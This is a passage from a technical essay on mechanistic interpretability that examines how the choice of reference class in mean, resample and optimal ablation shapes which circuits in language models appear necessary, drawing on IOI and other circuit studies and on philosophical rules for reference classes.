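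The researchers also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. They used much the same components in every language, but those components often received language-specific signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and syntactic distance was 0.83, though it was based on only six pairs of languages.

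Two circuits can thus share components but use them differently, just as circuits with different edges can do the same job. But Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether circuits from one family work on another. For GPT-2 small, a direct test would be to remove the signal that marks a name as the second item in a pair. If the descriptions of the signals are right, this should hurt performance much more when the correct name comes second than when it comes first.

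Li and Subramani found a case where combining results across prompts misses the features that the model needs for the task. In Gemma-2-2B, they ablated the 256 sparse autoencoder features that ranked as important on at least half of the IOI prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. But when they ablated each prompt's own most important features, the log probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They infer that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt.

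### The size of the parts

Li and Subramani also tested whether circuits recur within a task and differ between tasks. They used six tasks, from addition to school science questions, and five models with roughly two to four billion parameters. They define consistency as the share of one prompt's circuit that also appears in the circuits of at least half of the task's prompts. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's.

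They calculated the gap first with zeros and then with means over altered prompts for the task under test, such as multiple-choice questions with the answers reordered. Each token position had its own mean. The necessity scores in the table are relative to matched random groups.

| Parts that make up the circuit | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means |
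|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Overlap is not a reliable sign of a shared mechanism. Read that way, the first row would suggest, implausibly, that addition and science questions use much the same mechanism, and the second row that nearly every prompt has its own. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, but 14 of them were MLP layers, each of which contains thousands of neurons that different tasks could use in different ways.

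The search method also affects overlap. When the researchers used two methods on the same task, the resulting component circuits shared 23% of their parts. When they used one method on two different tasks, the circuits shared 56%. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

The rerun with mean ablation used the same circuits and evaluation prompts. The accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for components and 0.86 for neurons. The main exceptions were neuron circuits from the second search method in the two Llama models, where necessity fell from 0.48 to 0.39 and from 0.49 to 0.36.

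This is good evidence that the contrast between components and neurons doesn't depend on zeros. But the rerun compares one reference set with none, so it can't show how results would differ between two reference classes. The researchers also kept the circuits from the original search, and a new search might have found other circuits with a different contrast.

### Comparisons that change only the replacements

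Only comparisons that keep the evaluation prompts fixed can isolate the effect of the reference set.

| Comparison | Evaluation prompts | Source of replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Makou and colleagues, circuits from different bands | Change | Changes with the prompts |
| Makou and colleagues, three ablations of the same circuits | Fixed | Changes |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, redrawn samples, new datasets and paraphrases | Change | Changes with the prompts |
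| *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, means, matched prompts and noise | Fixed | Changes |
| Li and Subramani, zeros and means | Fixed | Changes |
| Franco and colleagues, name order, wording and language | Change | None |

Switching from resampling to means changes the kind of ablation as well as the reference set, even when the prompts are fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* includes a cleaner comparison, between a mean pooled over token positions and a separate mean for each position. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the greater-than task, the pooled mean gave a circuit of 28 edges and the per-position means gave one of 33. The reported overlap implies that the two circuits shared only 14 edges. Matched prompts gave a circuit of 16 edges, all of which were also in the pooled-mean circuit.

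The 28-edge circuit disagreed with the full model on 19% of inputs, and the 16-edge circuit disagreed on 20%. The smaller circuit may leave out edges whose information the matched prompts supply, although the search would also score edges differently for other reasons. The circuit from per-position means disagreed on 41% of inputs, so it is a worse description of the same computation rather than evidence of a different one.

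On IOI, the pooled and per-position circuits shared only two of the 11 edges that appeared in either, but they disagreed with the full model on 72% and 82% of inputs, so neither is a good account of how the model does the task. The study also reports an overlap of 8.6% on the greater-than task when it replaced the pooled mean with matched prompts. But the comparison also changed how the search combined scores across prompts, from a sum to a median, so the low overlap can't be attributed to the reference set alone.

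The researchers also varied the contrast by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. In GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, they tried nine noise strengths from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. Weak noise leaves most of the information about a word in place, while strong noise can remove it. The edges that matter at one strength may not matter at another, even though the model processes the original prompt the same way each time.

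## Rules for choosing the reference class

A researcher has to choose a reference class before running a mean or resample ablation. Reichenbach's and Salmon's rules for choosing a reference class for probabilities can both be adapted to activations. Interpretability researchers have also based the class on their research question, replaced typical activations with an optimised constant, and reported results for several classes.

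The invented prompt with three components can be used to test all of these rules. The format component adds 2 to the model's margin, the position component adds 1, and the name component adds 3. A component counts as necessary if ablating it lowers the margin by more than 0.5.

### The narrowest class with enough data

Under Reichenbach's rule, a researcher narrows the class by adding shared properties, such as position, template and place, as long as enough prompts remain to estimate the average well. Replacements from a narrower class are closer on average to the original activation and fit the rest of the sentence better. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's tests on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, matching the place and object cut the circuit's average divergence from the full model almost ninefold. Damage that remains after matching is less likely to come from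 a clash between two unrelated sentences.

Requiring enough data does little to stop the narrowing, because a researcher with templates can write new prompts at will. Even with the template, place and object fixed, 100 names give 9,900 ordered pairs. The researcher can therefore keep narrowing the class almost until only the prompt itself is left, and fewer components appear necessary as the class narrows. In the example, the number falls from three with general text to one with the same template, and then to none.

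Gao and colleagues raise a related objection, that matched prompts miss any part of a circuit whose activations differ between pairs but not within them. They found that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits.

The rule could require the narrowing to stop before the class fixes the correct answer. This would rule out using the prompt itself as the class, and in the example it would keep the name component on the list, but the ablation could still miss earlier steps of a longer computation. Suppose the class consists of IOI prompts with random names in the original order. The correct answer varies, but the repeated name is always the second one, so the heads that detect the repetition appear unnecessary, as they did in Wang and colleagues' tests. To avoid this, the class would have to vary everything the model works out on the way to the answer, but the researcher usually runs the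 experiment to find out what that is.

The rule is more useful once someone has decided what must vary. Holding everything else constant then reduces the side effects of the replacement.

### The broadest homogeneous class

Under Salmon's rule, a researcher starts with a broad class and divides it only by properties that make a difference. For mean ablation, a class $R$ is homogeneous for a component if

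$$\overline{f(x, \mu_{R \cap C})} = \overline{f(x, \mu_R)}$$

for every admissible property $C$. As before, $f(x, v)$ is the score with activation $v$ and the bars are averages over the evaluation set, while $\mu_{R \cap C}$ is the average activation over the members of $R$ that have the property. For resample ablation, the average score over draws has to stay the same instead. The rule avoids pointless conditions and leaves more data for each average. In the example, the format component contributes 2 in every template, so separate averages for each template would gain nothing.

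To test whether a suspected property such as the template matters, a researcher can compute an average activation for each template, run the ablation with each average and record how much the results vary. Some variation will appear by chance because each average comes from a limited sample. To estimate how much, the researcher can shuffle the template labels many times and repeat the calculation after each shuffle. If the real templates give more variation than 95% of the shuffles, the template is probably relevant.

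Unsuspected properties are harder to find. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) suggests one approach, developed for the related problem of dividing the credit for a model's prediction among its inputs. To explain why a model had predicted a low income for a well-educated person, Merrick and Taly compared this person with many reference people, one at a time, and grouped the reference people by the explanation each comparison gave.

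The average effect of capital gains over all reference people was only −0.03. Nearly all of that came from one group, with 4.4% of the reference people, in which the effect was −0.70. Another group, with 55% of the reference people, resembled the person so closely that no input had much effect.

The same method would work for resample ablation, which gives a separate effect for every draw. A researcher could group the draws by their effect, look for a property that each group shares, and check it on new draws.

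Li and Janson describe another test. Let $L(x, v)$ be the divergence between the full model's output on $x$ and its output when the component's activation is $v$. Instead of one replacement, the researcher trains $k$ constants $a_1, \dots, a_k$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{j \le k} L(x, a_j)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts and each prompt gets whichever constant works best for it. If one constant already gives a loss near zero, the component's variation doesn't matter on these prompts. If two are needed, the component seems to sort the prompts into two kinds. However, extra constants can never raise the minimum, and the choice of constant can itself reveal something about the prompt. A researcher would still have to find a property, such as name order, that predicts the best constant for new prompts.

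A third test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. If a probe can tell the two name orders apart on new prompts, the activations differ between them, though the difference may not affect the score. If the probe fails, that is weaker evidence that the activations are the same. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that removing the direction a probe uses doesn't remove the property it read, and recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before drawing conclusions. Someone who has adjusted a reference class to make it uniform should also train a new probe afterward.

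None of these tests determines which properties are admissible. If the researcher divides the task prompts by their correct name, the name component contributes an average of 3 among prompts with the same answer as the one under test. Replacing its contribution with that average has no effect, so the component appears unnecessary. Salmon's restriction doesn't exclude this division, because anyone can find the correct name by reading the prompt, without looking at the model's score. The division has to count as inadmissible because the researcher wants to know how the model finds the name.

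Whether a reference class is homogeneous also depends on the score. The format component raises the logits of all names equally, so it affects the margin over the whole vocabulary but not the logit difference between two names. If the score is the logit difference, no division of general text would change the result for this component, so general text would be a homogeneous class.

Real classes will rarely pass these tests exactly. This is a smaller problem for ablation than for Salmon's theory of explanation, because a researcher can ignore divisions that change the effect too little to alter the conclusion. In the example, dividing the task prompts by template changes the effect of ablating the position component from 0.6 to 0, which crosses the threshold of 0.5, so the researcher can't ignore that division.

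Each component may need a different class, which is a harder problem. The class of all task prompts is homogeneous across templates for the format component but not for the position component. Giving each component its own broadest homogeneous class makes their scores incomparable, but a shared class has to be narrow enough for the most sensitive component, which leads back towards Reichenbach's rule.

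### Letting the question decide

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts doesn't determine a correct circuit without a specified ablation and score. They advise researchers to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform, and to describe their procedure precisely.

In a comment on Miller and colleagues' post, one reader argued that a clearly asked question has one correct kind of ablation. For example, someone who wants to know what it takes to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zeros. A co-author of the study agreed that this was the point they had been trying to make. Another commenter noted that mean ablation is underspecified without a dataset. A clear question therefore has to specify the reference class as well as the kind of ablation.

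Nobody in this exchange thinks the choice of reference class is arbitrary once the question is clear, but it is less certain that researchers ask clear enough questions. "How does GPT-2 small choose between the two names?" implies that the reference prompts should also call for a name, without favouring the right one. It doesn't specify whether they should have the same place and object, which can matter a great deal.

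*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), shows how the choice of replacement prompt can help define the task being studied. If the replacement prompt has a random name in place of one of the originals, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* shows how a research question can determine the reference class. It studied a model that had learned to add one to every sum, and aimed to isolate the step of adding one. It therefore took each head's replacement output from a run on the same problem with ordinary addition, which differs from the original only in the rule.

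Merrick and Taly made the general case for this approach using Shapley values. A Shapley value is a player's share of the winnings in a cooperative game, based on how much the player adds to each possible team. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the inputs as players and the prediction as the winnings. When an input is missing from a team, its value comes from a reference distribution, so this method also has a reference class problem.

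Merrick and Taly illustrate the effect of the reference class with a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. In the applicant pool, 90% are men, so replacing a male applicant's sex with that of a random applicant lowers the average score from 1 to 0.9, and being male gets a credit of 0.1. If the reference distribution gives all combinations of inputs equal weight, half of the replacements are women and the credit is 0.5. If the reference class contains only women, the credit is 1. Although the model uses nothing but the applicant's sex, being male seems to matter little against the actual pool because nearly everyone in it is male.

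Merrick and Taly conclude that people must deliberately choose the reference distribution, as a "first-class argument" of the method, to match a contrastive question. To explain why a student got a B+, they would compare the work with submissions that got an A−, not with the whole class. In a lending example, they asked why a model had rejected an application from someone with a high income. When they compared the application with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio each had an effect of 0.00. When they used only accepted applications, the effects were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest effect in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11.

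Their method replaces inputs and ablation replaces activations inside the model, but a contrastive question can determine the reference class for both. If the question is why the model predicts "Mary" rather than another name, the next word in the reference prompts should also be a name. To explain why it predicts a name at all, the reference text should mostly continue with something else.

This resembles Hájek's move to conditional probability in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), which leaves open which conditional probability to act on. In an ablation experiment, the researcher has a particular use for the result, so they can often choose the reference class based on the research question.

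A researcher can choose the question after seeing the result. In the three-component example, a circuit that contains only the name component has a faithfulness of 53% when the reference class is general text and 100% when it is the same template. Someone who wants to publish a small, faithful circuit can pick the second class and then say that the question was always about choosing between names. Trying several reference sets also makes a false positive more likely. If a component that does nothing has a 5% chance of passing the threshold with each of five independent reference sets, it has about a 23% chance of passing with at least one.

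The usual remedy is to fix the class in advance. Mueller and colleagues assign every prompt a fixed set of partners, so that nobody can choose partners that make a method look good. They also keep a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. A researcher who works alone could write down the question and the class before running anything. If the question emerges only from exploring the data, testing it on new prompts guards against a chance result, but not against having picked the most favorable question. A class fixed in advance can still be a bad choice, and a shared benchmark can lead many researchers to use it.

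### Replacing the typical activation with the best constant

Li and Janson avoid the notion of a typical activation altogether. They ask how well the model could have done on a task without the component. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[L(x, v)\right],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of prompts for the task. The component's importance is the average loss that remains,

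$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[L(x, a^*)\right].$$

There is no general formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean activation and adjust it in small steps that reduce the loss.

The argument for this choice depends on the difference between deletion, which removes information about the prompt, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. A total ablation uses a replacement that is independent of the prompt, so it deletes all the information the component carried about the prompt. Since this is true of every total ablation, if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. The least damaging one therefore gives the best estimate of the effect of deletion.

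Li and Janson prove that no total ablation does less damage than optimal ablation. Let $A$ be the replacement, which may be random, and let $g(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x, v)]$ be the average loss with a constant $v$. The proof has three steps:

1. Because $A$ is independent of the prompt, fixing $A = v$ doesn't change the distribution of prompts. The average loss given $A = v$ is therefore $g(v)$.
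2. Averaging over the possible values of $A$ gives a total loss of $\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$.
3. By the definition of $a^*$, $g(v)$ is at least $g(a^*)$ for every $v$. An average of such values can't be smaller than $g(a^*)$, so $\Delta \ge \Delta_{\text{opt}}$.

They compared the methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task by ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small in turn. They consider matched prompts the best earlier way to isolate the effect of deletion, so they checked how closely each method's ranking of the components agreed with the ranking from matched prompts.

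| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched prompts | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random IOI prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

The correlation of 0.907 suggests that optimal ablation identifies much the same important components as matched prompts do, without needing a partner for every prompt. However, matched prompts are an imperfect benchmark because they also cause some spoofing.

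Optimal constants also made small circuits look much better. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges intact, the best IOI circuit's loss was 32% lower with optimal constants than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means, and 88% lower than with random draws.

The definition still depends on a reference class, because the minimum is taken over $D$. Suppose a component's activation equals the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the model chooses only between these names, and the full model is always certain of the right one. If Mary is correct on half of the prompts, the best constant is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If Mary is correct on 90% of them, the best constant is about 2.2, which gives "Mary" a probability of 90%, and the loss falls to 0.33. At 99%, it is 0.06. If Mary is always correct, a large enough constant brings the loss as close to zero as anyone likes, and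 the component appears unnecessary. With a share $q$ of Mary prompts, the optimal loss is

$$-q \ln q - (1-q) \ln (1-q),$$

the entropy of the answer, which measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone reads the prompt. The component does the same thing in every case, and only the mix of prompts changes.

Narrowing the distribution has the same effect here as it did with means. If a researcher divides $D$ into parts and fits a constant to each, the average loss can't rise, because every part could keep the old constant. If each prompt had its own part, each constant could equal the original activation and every loss would be zero.

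Li and Janson also had to choose which token positions would share a constant. For single components, they fitted a separate constant to each position, up to the length of the shortest prompt. For circuits, they used one constant at all positions except the first and initialized it to a mean that excluded early positions, which they thought might behave unusually. Optimal ablation thus removes the arbitrary choice of replacement value, but researchers still have to choose the prompts and positions used to optimize it.

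Optimising the replacement can also reveal abilities that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk for circuits but think it unlikely on complex tasks, because unused mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

Drori's results are a reason for caution, though the search there chose which units to keep, not which constants to insert. The prompts had the form "when Leo waited, Mia urged", followed by "him" or "her" to match the first name. In the search prompts, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports that 77 of 100 searches reached a low enough loss to count. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender. The full model gave it 81% on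 those prompts, so it can't have been using that shortcut.

The danger is smaller when a researcher ablates a single component, because a constant carries no information about the current prompt. For circuits, the researcher can fit the constants on one kind of prompt and test them on another, such as prompts where the two names have the same gender. A commenter on Drori's post recommends a stricter test, which ablates random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the units outside the circuit. A circuit that relies on several ablated units cancelling out would fail this test.

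A researcher could instead switch off random components during training, so that zero comes to mean "no information". Li and Janson note that this would make zero ablation more accurate, but the researcher would then be studying a different model. Such training also encourages redundancy between components, which makes each one harder to interpret.

### Reporting several classes

Another response is to run the experiment with several reference classes and claim only what holds for all of them. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applies this to ESM-3, a model of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The researchers searched for the circuit that recognises repeated segments in a chain. They made the replacement sequences in four ways, including hiding amino acids, reordering them and substituting others from a standard table of similarities. They then tested the circuit found with each kind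 of replacement using the other kinds. They conclude that the choice of replacement affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

Agreement across reference classes is convincing only if the classes differ in a way that could have changed the result. The agreement in the grammar study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues mostly fails this test, because the means it compares with zeros are themselves near zero. Li and Subramani's rerun with means over altered prompts is better evidence.

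The list of classes also determines which components are necessary for every class on it. In the three-component example, if the list is general text and the same template, only the name component is necessary for both. If the list is general text with and without a fixed position, the format component is too. If the list includes the prompt itself, no component is necessary for every class. Someone who claims only what holds for every class therefore has to justify the list, which is no easier than justifying a single class.

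Disagreement between reference classes can be more informative than agreement, so a researcher who reports only where the classes agree can miss a finding. In the example, ablating the format component lowers the margin by 1.8 when the replacement activations come from general text and by 0 when they come from task prompts. The component must therefore supply something that task prompts share and general text mostly lacks.

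It is better to use classes that differ in one named property at a time and to report the results for all of them. Some conclusions don't require the classes to agree. Merrick and Taly prove that an input that can never change a model's output gets no credit under any of the reference distributions their method allows. Likewise, if changing an activation never changes the output, ablating it has no effect with any class. A clear effect with one class is therefore enough to show that the output depends on the component. To show that a component does nothing, a researcher would have to rule out an effect with every possible replacement, which no list of classes can do.

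An average effect for each reference class may not be enough either. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of a bicycle rental model by comparing it with many other hours. The time of day had an average effect of 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, yet it was the most important input in over 60% of the comparisons, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancelled out in the average. The 95% confidence interval for the average ran from −36 to 15 with 100 comparisons and from 0.0 to 5.1 with the full test set. Averaging over resample ablations can hide opposite effects in the same way, so a report should give the spread of the effects and the number of draws.

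A researcher can also use a single class and limit the claim to it. *Circuit Condensation* takes all its replacements from matched prompts and compares circuit sizes only under that convention. It states that a circuit's edge count doesn't mean the circuit would work with all other activity set to zero.

### One claim written out in full

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the format component in the example makes the model predict a name at the end of the prompt. The question contrasts names with other words, so most of the reference texts should continue with a word that isn't a name. The researcher isn't studying the effect of position, so it should be held constant. General text at the same position meets both conditions.

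Suppose also that the component contributes 2 in the one text in ten where a name comes next, and nothing in the others. Its average contribution is then 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With 400 reference texts, the standard error is 0.03, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.06 on each side. The researcher could report:

> At the last token of this prompt, the format component is necessary relative to general text at the same position. Replacing its activation with the average over 400 such texts lowers the margin of the correct name over the whole vocabulary from 6 to 4.2. The drop of 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.74 to 1.86) exceeds our threshold of 0.5. Replacing the activation with the average over task prompts from all templates does not change the margin.

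The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of reference texts, because the claim is about one prompt. A claim about the whole task would need many prompts and an interval that reflects variation across them. Readers learn from the last sentence of the report that the component's contribution is common to all the task prompts, so it can't explain why the model chooses Mary over another name.
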